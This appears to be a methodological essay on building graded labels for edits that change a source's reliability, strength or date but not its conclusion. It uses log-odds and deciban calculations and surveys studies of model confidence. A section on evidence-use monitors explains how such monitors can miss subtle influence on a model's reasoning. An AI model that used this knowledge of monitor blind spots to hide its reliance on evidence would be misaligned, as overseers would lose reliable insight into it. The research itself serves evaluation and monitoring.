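# Graded ground truth for evidence that should change a model's confidence but not its answer

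## Confidence, evidence and the two shifts to be measured

Language models often answer questions from material they are given, such as search results, uploaded files or notes from an earlier step of a task. This material varies in quality. A controlled trial and an anonymous post may support the same answer, and a careful reader would give that answer in both cases but be more confident in it after reading the trial. To test whether a model makes the same distinction, researchers need questions with graded labels, which record how much the model's confidence should change when the quality of the evidence changes but the answer it supports does not.

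A user asks a model whether a bridge is open to lorries today. The model reads a traffic bulletin that lists the bridge as open, with a note that the bulletin has been right 90% of the time, and answers yes. If only the figure in the note changes, to 60%, the model answers yes again. That is the right answer unless the model had some reason to expect a closure, because a bulletin that is right 60% of the time is still evidence that the bridge is open. But the model should be less confident the second time, and its two answers don't show whether it was.

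In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) put a similar note into some of their prompts. The note gives a source's estimate of the chance that a coin's next toss will be heads, along with how often checks judged the source's earlier reports accurate (95% or 55% of the time). A sensible observer would discount the estimate from the start and drop it once observed tosses contradicted it. Of the six models the team ran on its own machines, only Qwen3-32B did both.

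### Bayes' rule in odds form

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to an answer or claim, whether it states that probability in words or a researcher reads it from the model's internals. To work out how far confidence should move, it helps to switch from probabilities to odds. The odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1−p), so a probability of 0.60 is odds of 1.5. Bayes' rule then takes a very simple form:

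odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a paper he wrote during the Second World War, Turing (2015) called this rule the factor principle and used it to test possible keys to a cipher.

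For a yes-or-no question, and under some assumptions about how a source makes its errors, a source that is right 90% of the time gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9. For a source that is right 60% of the time, the ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Suppose that before reading any bulletin, the model gives a probability of 0.60 to the bridge being open, which is odds of 1.5. A bulletin from the 90% source saying the bridge is open raises the odds to 13.5, a probability of 0.931. The same bulletin from the 60% source raises them to 2.25, a probability of 0.692. The answer is yes in both cases, but the confidence differs by 24 percentage points.

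Now suppose the model starts at 0.95, perhaps because the bridge hardly ever closes. The initial odds are 19, and the same two bulletins raise them to 171 and 28.5, which are probabilities of 0.994 and 0.966. The gap has shrunk to 3 points, although the bulletins are the same.

### Decibans, and why labels belong on the log-odds scale

The shrinking gap comes from the choice of scale. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so the new log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) equal the old log-odds plus the weight of evidence (the logarithm of the likelihood ratio). Turing measured these quantities in decibans, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm. I. J. Good, Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, explains in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) that the name comes from Banbury, the town where the codebreakers' scoring sheets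 were printed.

Turing illustrated the addition with a man who may have died of heart failure, using figures that he admitted were "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate". One man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds are 1/4, or about −6 decibans. The man died in bed, which is 8/3 times as common among heart-failure deaths as among others and so adds 4.3 decibans. His father died of heart failure, which adds 3.8, and his bedroom was on the ground floor, which adds 10. The total is about 12 decibans above even odds, or 16 to 1 in favour. Adding the scores is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, both among men who died of heart failure and among men who did not. The scores of two bulletins that copy from the same agency could not simply be summed, because the bulletins are not independent.

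On this scale the 90% bulletin is worth 9.5 decibans and the 60% bulletin 1.8. The difference is 7.8 once the rounding is done at the end, and it stays at 7.8 wherever the model starts:

| Confidence before the bulletin | After the 90% bulletin | After the 60% bulletin | Gap in points | Gap in decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.794 | 0.391 | 40 | 7.8 |
| 0.60 | 0.931 | 0.692 | 24 | 7.8 |
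| 0.95 | 0.994 | 0.966 | 3 | 7.8 |

This is the main reason for storing labels in log-odds. Models differ in their starting confidence, and a label of "24 points" would be right for a model that starts at 0.60 but badly wrong for one that starts at 0.95. A label of 7.8 decibans describes the edit and does not depend on where the model starts. Anyone who knows a model's starting confidence can convert it to points.

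Good's *Weight of Evidence* gives a more general argument against measuring evidence by differences of probability. Moves from 1/2 to 3/4 and from 3/4 to 1 are the same size, but the second ends in certainty, which no ordinary piece of evidence could justify. Good also shows why the logarithm is the right replacement. If the weight of a piece of evidence depends only on how probable the evidence is when the claim is true and when it is false, and the final probability depends only on that weight and the initial probability, then the weight must be a function of the likelihood ratio. If weights must also add up, the function must be the logarithm of that ratio, in any chosen unit.

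Writing labels in decibans is also practical because the labeller doesn't have to choose a prior probability, which is often hard to determine. Good gives the example of the accused in a trial, whose initial probability of guilt is far smaller if the jury thinks of them as a random person in the world than as a resident of the village where the crime took place.

I think a 3-point gap matters for most uses of confidence. A confidence of 0.994 implies about 6 errors in 1,000, and 0.966 implies about 34, nearly six times as many. Someone who sends lorries over the bridge every day would want to know which rate applied. The gap may still be too small to measure, though. A model that gives its confidence only in round numbers may give 95% in both cases, and then no choice of scale, including decibans, will recover the difference.

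One guide to how fine the labels should be is I. J. Good's view that a deciban, or perhaps half of one, is about the smallest change in the weight of evidence that human intuition can perceive. A deciban is a likelihood ratio of about 5/4. The difference between the two bulletins is well above that minimum.

### Observed shift and warranted shift

The two versions of the bridge question form a counterfactual pair, meaning two inputs that differ only in one deliberate change to the evidence. This change is a conclusion-preserving edit because it alters the source's reliability but not its conclusion. The observed shift is the change in the model's confidence between the two inputs. The warranted shift, which a graded label records, is the change in confidence that the edit justifies. For the bridge pair, the warranted shift is a fall of 7.8 decibans when 90% becomes 60%.

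A flip is a change in the model's top answer between the two inputs. An edit can cause a flip even if it preserves the source's conclusion. In the top row of the table, a model that initially gives yes a probability of 0.30 should answer yes after the 90% bulletin and no after the 60% bulletin. Whether a pair produces a flip therefore depends on the model's initial probability as well as on the edit, and designers who want pairs without flips have to consider both when choosing questions.

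The observed shift can be smaller or larger than the warranted shift. A model that reports 0.90 in both versions has an observed shift of zero, even though the evidence should have changed its confidence. A model that reports 0.95 and then 0.55 has shifted by 11.9 decibans, about 50% more than the edit justifies. Both models answer yes in both versions, so counting correct answers would not distinguish them.

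Studies of how models revise their confidence often measure only the observed shift. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models short descriptions of a scene and a hypothesis about it, then added one sentence that human annotators had marked as strengthening or weakening the hypothesis. Across 15 model configurations, the stated probability moved in the marked direction by 16 to 29 points on average. Introducing the same sentence with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned" reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15. This change of wording is close to a conclusion-preserving edit. Jhang expressly makes no claim about whether a 5-point reduction for hearsay, for example, is too small, too large or about right, because the annotators recorded only a direction.

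Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) assume in *From Evidence to Belief* that stronger evidence for a claim should produce higher confidence in it. They compare a model's confidence after it reads a reputable source with its confidence after it reads an anonymous post that supports the same answer. Their assumption determines the direction of the warranted shift but not its size, so a model that moved by a tenth of a point in the right direction would pass.

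Both quantities appear in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), by Igoe, Grand and colleagues. The models read experimental results bearing on a biological hypothesis, one at a time, and state a probability after each. The observed shift is the change in log-odds, measured in decibans. The team then checks whether hypotheses were supported as often as shifts of that size imply. For one untrained model answering without a reasoning step, the shifts were about eight times larger than the outcomes justified, which the shifts alone could not have shown.

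Neither shift captures how much evidence lies behind the model's confidence. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses of a coin and someone who has seen twenty heads in forty may both put the chance of heads at 0.5. After one more head, under the rule that Li and colleagues use, the first person's estimate rises to 0.60 and the second's only to 0.51. An observed shift of zero therefore shows that the model's confidence did not move, but the edit might still have had an effect that would appear only when further evidence arrives.

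### What an evidence-use monitor does

An evidence-use monitor judges, from a model's output or internal activations, whether the model relied on a given piece of evidence. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) studies such monitors. The model answers a question that contains a hint, and the monitor scores its reliance on the hint between 0 and 1. The correct label comes from a comparison with a run without the hint, which is not available to the monitor. Some of the monitors are language models that read the text, and one uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes as it produces each word.

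Researchers should score such a tool against the observed shift. Suppose a model ignores the note about the bulletin's accuracy and gives 0.90 both times. A monitor that reports no reliance on the note is correct, even though the model has reasoned badly. If researchers scored the monitor against the warranted shift, they would mark this accurate report wrong. They do need the warranted shift to judge whether the model weighed its evidence well, and even a perfect monitor would not supply it.

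Most existing tests of whether models use their context rely on evidence that reverses the conclusion. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), for instance, edits a passage so that it contradicts a fact the model already knows, such as the location of a famous landmark. An answer counts as coming from the context if it matches the edited value, and from memory if it matches the original. Such tests report the share of answers from each source. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier experiments of this type. In one, 47% of answers matched the model's memory, and in the other, 96% matched the passage. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. That effect is real, but the percentages don't show how far the model moved on any one question.

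Monitors have the same limitation when researchers validate them on the same material. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) presents DarkLens, a detector that estimates reliance on context from the share of a hidden state that lies in directions with almost no direct effect on the choice of the next word. When the team scrambled those components in four layers of the model Qwen3-8B, the proportion of questions on which the model favoured the passage's answer fell from 0.88 to 0.22 on one benchmark, while its recall of facts without any passage barely changed. This is good evidence that the components are involved in using context. But the passages in that benchmark contradict real-world facts, so the experiment tested evidence strong enough to change the answer itself. The DarkLens score is continuous and might well track weaker influences, but the experiment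 didn't test this.

A model that is 95% sure of the original fact must shift by at least 12.8 decibans before its answer changes, and by 25.6 if it ends up 95% sure of the edited one. The bulletin edit warrants a shift of only 7.8 decibans. A monitor that responded only to shifts above 10 decibans could therefore get every reversed-conclusion question right and still detect nothing when a well-calibrated model lowered its confidence on the 60% bulletin.

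A monitor can also succeed on reversed conclusions without detecting influence. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* includes a baseline that predicts reliance whenever the model's answer matches the hint. The scoring rule in *Encode Once, Answer Many* defines using the context as matching the passage, so the same baseline would always be right under that rule. On the bridge pair, it would give the same verdict for both bulletins, since both list the bridge as open and the model answers yes to both.

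## Changing a source's strength, reliability or date while keeping its conclusion

The two bulletins about the bridge differ in only one number, so the rest of the text is obviously the same. Most sources have no such number. A reader judges them by details such as the size of a trial, the name of a journal or the year of publication, and someone trying to change one of these details can easily change several.

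### Building one pair

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model is more confident in a finding from a large trial than in the same finding from a small one. She first chooses a question, such as whether a drug called tarvex lowers blood pressure in adults, and an answer that both versions will support, in this case yes. Tarvex is an invented name, so the model can't know the answer from its training. She also has to write the claim down exactly, because the same edit can preserve one claim and undermine another. For example, changing the reported fall from 12 mmHg to 3 mmHg preserves the claim that tarvex lowers blood pressure but undermines the claim that it lowers it substantially.

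Next she chooses one attribute to vary, here the number of patients, and writes the stronger version: "In a trial that assigned 1,200 adults at random to tarvex or a dummy pill, blood pressure fell by 6 mmHg more on tarvex." To make the weaker version, she copies this sentence and replaces 1,200 with 60, which keeps the length and wording matched. If she wrote it afresh, she might make it shorter or add a word like "claimed", and the model might respond to those differences instead of the number of patients.

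She then checks that the conclusion survived by showing each version to readers who haven't seen the other and asking what it implies about the claim. If readers of the 60-patient version answer "nothing either way", she needs a milder edit, because this one has removed the conclusion. A statistician might well give that answer, since chance can produce a difference of 6 mmHg in so small a group. Finally, she adds control edits that should not change anyone's confidence.

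It also helps to check that the model under test can recognise the stronger source. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, did this with scenarios in which two sources disagree. They swapped the sources' accuracy records and changed nothing else. They asked the model in one request which source had the better record, and in a separate request which report to accept. Qwen3.8-27B named the better source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the records moved its choices by 0.0 percentage points. GPT-6 Sol named the better source every time, and its choices reversed completely. A model that doesn't react to an edit may therefore still have recognised the difference. The experiment measured choices, not confidence, so Qwen3.8-27B might have become less confident without changing its choices.

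### Separating what was found, who reports it and when

The tarvex sentence allows several edits, each of which preserves the claim that the drug lowers blood pressure:

| Attribute | Stronger version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,200 adults | 60 adults |
| Design | Researchers assigned the drug at random | Patients chose whether to take it |
| Effect size | A fall of 12 mmHg | A fall of 3 mmHg |
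| Who reports it | A medical journal | An anonymous forum post |
| Date | Published in 2025 | Published in 1985 |

The first three rows change what was found. The fourth changes only how the reader hears of the trial, as Jhang's "Someone said that" did. The last changes the date, which matters only if the finding becomes less likely to hold over time.

These attributes need separate labels because they can interact. Suppose a large and a small trial both detect a real effect 80% of the time, but the large one wrongly finds an effect 4% of the time and the small one 40%. Their likelihood ratios are 20 and 2, so swapping one for the other changes the weight of evidence by 10 decibans when the source reports the result faithfully. If the report instead comes from a forum where half of the posts are made up and always describe a fall in blood pressure, the likelihood ratios drop to 0.90/0.52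 and 0.90/0.70, and the same swap changes the weight of evidence by only 1.3 decibans. A label for sample size is therefore correct only for the reporter it was calculated with.

A researcher can test for such interactions by crossing the attributes. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) crosses a high- or low-credibility news outlet with a well-sourced article or one full of warning signs, which gives four versions of each article. Zhang and colleagues cross three attributes: the source's record, the independence of the reports and the quality of the current evidence. They vary the quality of the evidence by removing part of the identifier of the thing observed while leaving the reported value visible. A delivery log might give a parcel's location but only half of its tracking number, so the reader still knows what the log reports but is less sure that it concerns the right parcel.

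The prompt around the pair has to stay constant too. *Brand-as-Memory* measured how far the outlet overrode the article's content, and this measure fell by 89% when a model was told to weigh only the article's evidence and ignore the outlet.

A researcher can make a source more or less credible in two ways. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) distinguishes presumed credibility, which rests on general assumptions about a type of source, from reputed credibility, which rests on what third parties report about it. Naming a journal uses presumed credibility, while the note about the bulletin's accuracy uses reputed credibility. Names look more natural, but a stated record gives the researcher a number to calculate a label from.

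*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributes the same wrong answer to a source described as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. From the lowest level to the highest, measured deference rose from 1.3% to 58.6% in the Gemma model tested, but only from 7.4% to 9.6% in the GPT model. The paper calls this sensitivity to stated reliability rather than calibration, because the experiment didn't establish how much deference was right. Anyone who reuses the design for yes-or-no questions should leave out the 20% level, because a source that is right only 20% of the time on such questions is evidence for the opposite of what it reports. Changing the stated record from 90% to 20% would therefore reverse the conclusion that the evidence supports.

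Newer documents often come last in a prompt, and if a test always puts them there, it can't distinguish the effect of date from the effect of text order. Zhang and colleagues therefore varied event time and text order separately. For Qwen3.5-27B, changing the event time moved choices by 52.3 points, while changing only the text order moved them by 43.7.

### Four contrasts on science questions

Kim and colleagues built pairs of this general kind from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They gave GPT-4o each question with its correct answer and asked it to write stronger and weaker evidence for four contrasts:

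- **Credibility:** an authoritative source against an anonymous post or a private individual.
- **Specificity:** detailed evidence against a general mention.
- **Timeliness:** recent findings against older ones.
- **Experiment:** a controlled experiment against an observation by witnesses.

Each contrast has between 1,074 and 1,095 pairs. The team tested GPT-3.5-turbo on all of them and GPT-4o on 200. They measured the model's confidence in three ways: the probability the model stated with its answer, the probability of the answer's tokens (the word fragments a model produces), and the share of repeated samples that gave the most common answer.

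The models' stated confidence was higher with stronger evidence (p = 0.015), as was the confidence the team estimated by sampling (p = 0.038), but confidence measured from token probabilities was not (p = 0.758). The tests used average confidences rather than individual questions, so four contrasts and two models would give eight pairs of averages. The two low p-values therefore show that the averages rose fairly consistently with stronger evidence, but not on how many individual questions confidence rose.

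Another experiment in the same paper suggests why the token probabilities didn't respond. The team also wrote passages in which the right answer is a lucky guess, such as one where someone at a trivia night guesses "hemoglobin" because it sounds scientific. On SciQ, GPT-4o's average token probability was 0.621 with no evidence, 0.799 with the original passage and 0.833 with a lucky guess. The answer's presence in the text may be enough to raise the probability, whatever the reason given for it.

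Stronger evidence didn't always help the models answer correctly. When they stated their confidence, both models were more accurate but less confident with the less credible source and with the vaguer evidence. For timeliness and experiment, they were more accurate with the stronger evidence. Across all the contrasts, the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant under any readout.

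An appendix repeats the test with Gemini-1.5-Flash on 200 questions. The figures below give the result for the stronger version first, and the accuracy is for the prompt that asked for a stated confidence:

| Contrast | Stated confidence | Sampled confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 0.981 / 0.822 | 0.974 / 0.986 | 0.865 / 0.855 |
| Specificity | 0.976 / 0.944 | 0.978 / 0.981 | 0.795 / 0.870 |
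| Timeliness | 0.965 / 0.917 | 0.970 / 0.964 | 0.860 / 0.760 |
| Experiment | 0.974 / 0.933 | 0.973 / 0.982 | 0.830 / 0.785 |

Stated confidence fell by 3 to 16 points on all four contrasts when the evidence was weaker, but sampled confidence rose slightly on three of them.

The dataset can't show whether 16 points is a reasonable drop for a less credible source, because it only ranks the two versions of each pair. The team also asked GPT-4o for a middle level of credibility and specificity, but left it out because it was too similar to the others.

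The 16 points also can't be attributed to credibility alone. One example the team gave GPT-4o to imitate is about soils that form from volcanic ash. In the stronger version, a peer-reviewed study by university researchers offers detailed analysis. In the weaker one, a gardening enthusiast's blog post relies on "personal observations and informal tests". The versions differ in who reports the finding, how it was established and how long the text is (37 words in the stronger version, 27 in the weaker). They also make different claims. The study finds that soils from volcanic ash mostly contain compounds of aluminium and silicon, whereas according to the blog post, soils rich in these compounds often come from volcanic ash.

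Other contrasts have the same problem. The prompt for timeliness required the older evidence to predate the 18th century, so the soil example pairs a 2019 geochemistry paper with a 16th-century agricultural text. A reader might discount the older text because its author had no modern chemistry, which is a difference in method as much as in age. In one example for the experiment contrast, the weaker evidence is eyewitness accounts from the 1600s, so the date changes too.

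The tested models are also old. The newest date from 2024, several generations before GPT-6 Sol. The design is still useful, but the results are weak evidence about how current models behave.

### Controls whose warranted shift is zero

A model whose confidence falls when a source is weakened may be responding to the weaker evidence, or it may react to any change in the text. To tell which, a researcher also needs similar-looking edits that should not change the model's confidence.

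The label saying who wrote an argument can be changed without changing whether the argument is fallacious. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 people and three models the same news comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy. Each participant saw one of four labels (human, AI, human with AI assistance, AI with human assistance) or no label, and rated the logic of each comment and their own confidence on five-point scales. The models rated the comments under all five conditions.

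The labels strongly affected the human raters, who rated the logic of fallacious comments 2.40 on average without a label and 3.35 when the comments were labeled as written by a human. The models' logic ratings did not differ significantly between any two conditions after correction for multiple comparisons. Their confidence was also steady, except that Gemini 2.5 Flash was slightly less confident in its ratings of sound comments under the label "human with AI assistance" (4.50 on average) than without a label (4.71).

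The labels had a small but statistically significant overall effect on the models' logic ratings. For sound comments, all three models gave their lowest average rating under the AI label, between 0.2 and 0.3 of a point below the rating without a label. A researcher should therefore report the shift on control pairs as a number and compare it with the shift on real pairs. If a change of journal moves confidence by 5 points and a meaningless change moves it by 4, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the journal.

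Also, the warranted shift is exactly zero only for a reader who can judge the argument from its text. If AI-written comments contained fewer fallacies on average, a reader who was unsure about a comment could reasonably take the label into account. This matters for the study's comments because even expert annotators disagree substantially about them. Comments with clear-cut fallacies would make a stricter control.

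The order of two reports could also serve as a control, provided that it carries no information about when the events happened. The effect of order varied widely among the models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Changing it moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 0.2 points and Qwen3.5-27B's by 43.7.

Adding irrelevant text should not change a model's confidence either, but it did in experiments by Kim and colleagues. GPT-3.5-turbo's average stated confidence on SciQ was 0.851 with no evidence and 0.714 when the passage belonged to a different question in the set. With passages from an unrelated dataset, it was closer to the no-evidence figure. Researchers who pad the shorter version of a pair to match the longer one should therefore take the padding from an unrelated subject and test its effect separately.

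*Brand-as-Memory* uses the term "negative controls" for conditions, including a named expert and a credentialed author, that test whether a model responds to the outlet in particular or to any sign of authority. An expert's endorsement can be real evidence, so it can't serve as a control in which the model's confidence should stay the same.

### The no-flip condition

As the bridge example showed, even a perfectly built pair can warrant a change of answer if the reader starts out doubtful. For a yes-or-no question and a source that supports yes, both versions should lead to the same answer if

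log-odds before the source + weight of the weaker version > 0

The weaker version sets the limit because the stronger one moves the log-odds further in the same direction. The decision point is log-odds of zero, where yes and no are equally probable. The 60% bulletin adds 1.8 decibans, so the log-odds beforehand must be above −1.8, a probability of 0.40. The 90% bulletin alone would need a starting probability above only 0.10, so the reader who started at 0.30 falls between the two limits.

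If the model may also answer "not enough information", the decision point for yes is higher. Suppose the model should answer yes only when the probability exceeds 0.70, or 3.7 decibans. The starting probability must then be above 0.61 for the 60% bulletin to justify a yes.

Questions on which the model is already nearly certain leave almost no room for its confidence to move. At a starting probability of 0.99, the gap between the two bulletins' effects shrinks to about half a percentage point.

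Some models start close to this ceiling on SciQ. GPT-4o's average stated confidence was 0.925 before it read any evidence, so evidence could raise it by at most 7.5 percentage points. Invented facts avoid the problem because the researcher can set the starting probability by stating how often the bridge is open or how often drugs like tarvex work. When two sources disagree, using conflicting facts that are equally plausible, as in *Whose Facts Win?*, also avoids it.

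### Why flipped pairs should stay in the data

The condition describes what a careful reader would do. A model may still change its answer if the edit shifts its confidence too far or if it starts from a different probability than the researcher assumed. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, measured how often this happens in fact-checking. Their test, TrustSwap, swaps the HIGH and LOW labels on sources and keeps every text and source name fixed. Confidence moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons. But among pairs in which the model was at least 70% confident in at least one version, the verdict changed in 4% to 23% of cases for the Qwen3 models, and in up to 50% for another fact-checking model.

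Su and colleagues propose that changing the source labels should never change the verdict, though they accept that other standards are defensible. In log-odds terms, this standard is too strict, because weaker evidence may no longer reach the decision threshold. This could explain many of the changes they found. For one of their trained models, 78% of flips were to or from "not enough information". They consider complete reversals harder to justify, at least when the swap lowers every trusted source together, because no weighting of the texts by reliability would explain a switch from "supports" to "refutes". That is right if the verdict depends only on the texts, but a model that started with a low prior probability for the claim could correctly switch to "refutes" once the evidence was too weak to outweigh that prior.

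Discarding every pair on which the model's answer changed biases the sample, because a larger shift is more likely to cross the decision point. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.76, or 5 decibans, after the stronger version of every pair. The edit warrants a fall of 4 decibans, which would leave it at 0.56 and still answering yes. Its confidence actually falls by 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 decibans, each on a fifth of the pairs, so the average fall is the 4 decibans the edit warrants. But the falls of 6 and 8 produce flips. With those pairs discarded, the average fall is 2, and the model seems to move only half as far as it should.

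The same filter never removes a pair when the edit has no effect on the model's response, so it hides overreaction but not underreaction. It also leaves each model with a different set of pairs, so the models' averages are no longer comparable.

The solution is to select pairs before seeing how the model responds to them. The researcher measures the model's confidence without any source, adds the weight of the source's weaker version, and keeps the pairs that satisfy the no-flip condition. She discards none of them afterward. If the model's answer flips on some pairs, she reports how many and includes their confidence shifts with the rest.

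To measure a shift in confidence, both confidences must refer to the same claim. In one of the TrustSwap examples, a model supports a claim with a confidence of 0.95, then switches to "not enough information" with a confidence between 0.3 and 0.5. These are confidences in different verdicts, so the difference between them isn't a shift. Kim and colleagues' prompt has the same weakness, because it asks for a guess and the probability that the guess is correct. If the researcher instead asks both times for the probability that the bridge is open, a fall from 0.76 to 0.33 is a shift of 8 decibans, even though the answer has changed from yes to no.

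Flips can also be hard to count when the model answers in its own words, a problem that yes-or-no claims avoid. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), annotators found 8 of 100 labels questionable, and in five of those the new answer only reworded the old one or changed its level of detail, such as "rain" for "raindrops". Kim and colleagues found that Gemini-1.5-Flash was correct on 86% of questions with recent evidence and 76% with old evidence, so its answer went from right to wrong on at least a tenth of the questions, although both texts were supposed to contain the correct answer. Some of these may be real flips, but others may be differences in wording, because the team marked an answer as correct when enough of its words overlapped with the reference.

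## Calculating the warranted shift from a source's accuracy and age

The most direct way to label a pair is to calculate the warranted shift from facts about the source. For the two bulletins, the only fact needed was how often each had been right. This method doesn't require human judges or waiting for events to settle the question, but the researcher has to know how the source makes its mistakes. A wrong assumption about that can make the label badly wrong.

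### Accuracy with two answers and with four

The 90% bulletin has a likelihood ratio of 9 if we assume it is equally accurate on open and closed days. Any source whose accuracy r is the same in both cases has a likelihood ratio of r/(1−r).

A source's overall accuracy isn't enough to determine how far its report should shift a model's confidence. Suppose a bridge is open nine days in ten, and a bulletin's author lists it as open every day without checking. The bulletin is right 90% of the time, but it lists the bridge as open even when it's closed, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the report warrants no shift. A note that needs an exact label should therefore give the accuracy for each true answer, such as "right on 90% of open days and 90% of closed days".

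Now suppose the question is which of four crossings is closed, and the source names crossing B. If B is the closed one, the source names it with probability r. If another crossing is closed, the source must have made a mistake and picked B out of the three wrong answers. With k answers and evenly spread mistakes, that has probability (1−r)/(k−1), so the likelihood ratio is

r(k−1) ÷ (1−r)

At 60% accuracy, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 with two possible answers and 4.5 with four. A reader with no idea which of the four crossings is closed starts with a probability of 0.25 for each, or odds of 1/3. The report multiplies the odds for the crossing it names by 4.5, raising them to 1.5. That is a probability of 0.60, which matches the source's accuracy, as it should.

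| Accuracy | Ratio, two answers | Weight in decibans | Ratio, four answers | Weight in decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 75% | 3 | 4.8 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 9.5 | 27 | 14.3 |
| 95% | 19 | 12.8 | 57 | 17.6 |

Increasing the number of possible answers from two to four adds 4.8 decibans to every row, so the differences between rows stay the same. Changing the source's accuracy from 90% to 60% warrants a fall of 7.8 decibans with either two or four answers. A researcher who adds answer options can therefore keep her labels, but she must recheck the no-flip condition.

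This calculation works only if the source's mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong options. If the source picks the same tempting wrong answer whenever it is wrong, a report of that answer has a ratio of only 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, even with four options. Exam questions often include such an answer on purpose.

### A source that may only be guessing

Often a reader doesn't know whether a source has any real information. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of this situation in 2003, which Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) compare with a rival in *Formal models of source reliability*. The source is either informed, in which case it is always right, or it is guessing, in which case it says yes with a fixed probability a, whatever the truth. If the reader gives a probability q to the source being informed, a report of yes has the likelihood ratio

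(q + (1−q)a) ÷ ((1−q)a)

Suppose a guessing source says yes half the time. The ratio is then 0.9/0.1 when q is 0.8 and 0.6/0.4 when q is 0.2. The two bulletins have the same ratios, so for a single report, a source that is 80% likely to be informed gets the same label as one that is right 90% of the time. The ratio also depends on how often a guessing source says yes. If it does so nine times in ten, the ratio at q = 0.8 falls from 9 to 5.4.

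The model also shows how the report should change the reader's trust in the source. If the reader gave the claim a probability h beforehand, the probability that the source is informed becomes

hq ÷ (hq + (1−q)a)

This is lower than q whenever h is lower than a. An implausible report should therefore reduce trust in the source, because a guessing source is more likely than an informed one to produce it.

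Suppose the bridge rarely closes, so the reader gives closure a probability of 0.05, and a source with q = 0.8 reports that it is closed. Her confidence that it is closed should rise to 0.32, while her trust in the source should fall from 0.80 to 0.29. Trust in a source and confidence in a claim can therefore move in opposite directions, and Richardson (2025) warns in *Learning with Confidence* that the two are easily confused.

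The loss of trust reduces the label for the source's next report, but not for the report that caused it. That report's ratio of 9 already allows for the chance that the source was guessing, so a further discount would count the same doubt twice. If the source now makes a claim about a different bridge, the ratio is only 1.8, or 2.6 decibans instead of 9.5.

A designer who shows a model several reports from one source has to specify what "right 90% of the time" means. A single odd report should hardly affect trust in the source if thousands of checks established the figure and each report has an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrong, but it should affect trust a great deal if the source is an unknown blog that is either well informed or worthless.

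In the philosopher Erik Olsson's rival model, the reader spreads her belief over every possible accuracy, from always right to always lying. For a single report the ratio is M/(1−M), where M is the average of those accuracies, so the two models can again give the same label. Later, however, Olsson's reader can conclude that a source is a systematic liar and treat its reports as evidence for the opposite, while Bovens and Hartmann's reader can conclude at worst that it is guessing.

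There is some evidence that people reason roughly this way. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise both their belief in a claim and their trust in its sources, and the results supported Bovens and Hartmann's model. *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) divides trust into expertise and trustworthiness. In two experiments, its model broadly fitted people's ratings of how convincing an expert-backed claim was.

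That division is useful when writing notes about sources. Describing someone as a leading engineer is evidence that she knows the answer, but not that she reports it honestly. Suppose she knows it with probability 0.9 and otherwise guesses. If she is certainly honest, her report is worth 12.8 decibans. If there is an even chance that she says whatever suits her, regardless of the truth, q drops to 0.45 and the report is worth 4.2 decibans.

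### Repeated and copied reports

If a prompt contains the same bulletin twice, the second copy warrants no further shift. Once the reader has seen the first, she knows what a copy will say whether the bridge is open or closed, so the copy's likelihood ratio is 1. A second report adds weight only to the extent that it could have come out differently:

| What follows the 90% bulletin | Further warranted shift in decibans |
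|---|---|
| A copy of it | 0 |
| A report from an outlet that copies half the time and otherwise checks for itself with 90% accuracy | 2.4 |
| A second check by the same source, if it is 80% likely to be informed and otherwise guesses afresh | 2.8 |
| An independent bulletin that is also right 90% of the time | 9.5 |

The label for an exact copy is unusually reliable because assigning it doesn't require knowing the source's accuracy. The label is zero whether the source is a government registry or an anonymous account.

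*Whose Facts Win?* tested 13 open-weight models on prompts containing two tables about a fictional person, place or organisation. The tables disagreed on one detail, and the model had to choose between the two values. The team measured how far attributing the tables to invented sources moved the model's probability for an answer. Overall, the models preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users.

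The team then tested conflicts between a government source and social media in three ways. When tables from two different social media users agreed with each other and contradicted the government's, all 13 models favoured social media, and the source preference differed by an average of 33.9 points from the version with one table on each side. When one user's table appeared twice, the difference was 30.0 points and the models again favoured social media. When a single table listed both users as its sources, the difference was only 6.2 points and the models still favoured the government source.

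Two independent users might together outweigh a government office, so the correct response to two sources depends on accuracies that nobody specified. The response to the repeated table should have been zero, but it was nearly as large as the response to two different users. Naming two users above one table provides the same evidence as giving each user a separate copy, so the repeated text must account for the gap between 6.2 and 33.9 points.

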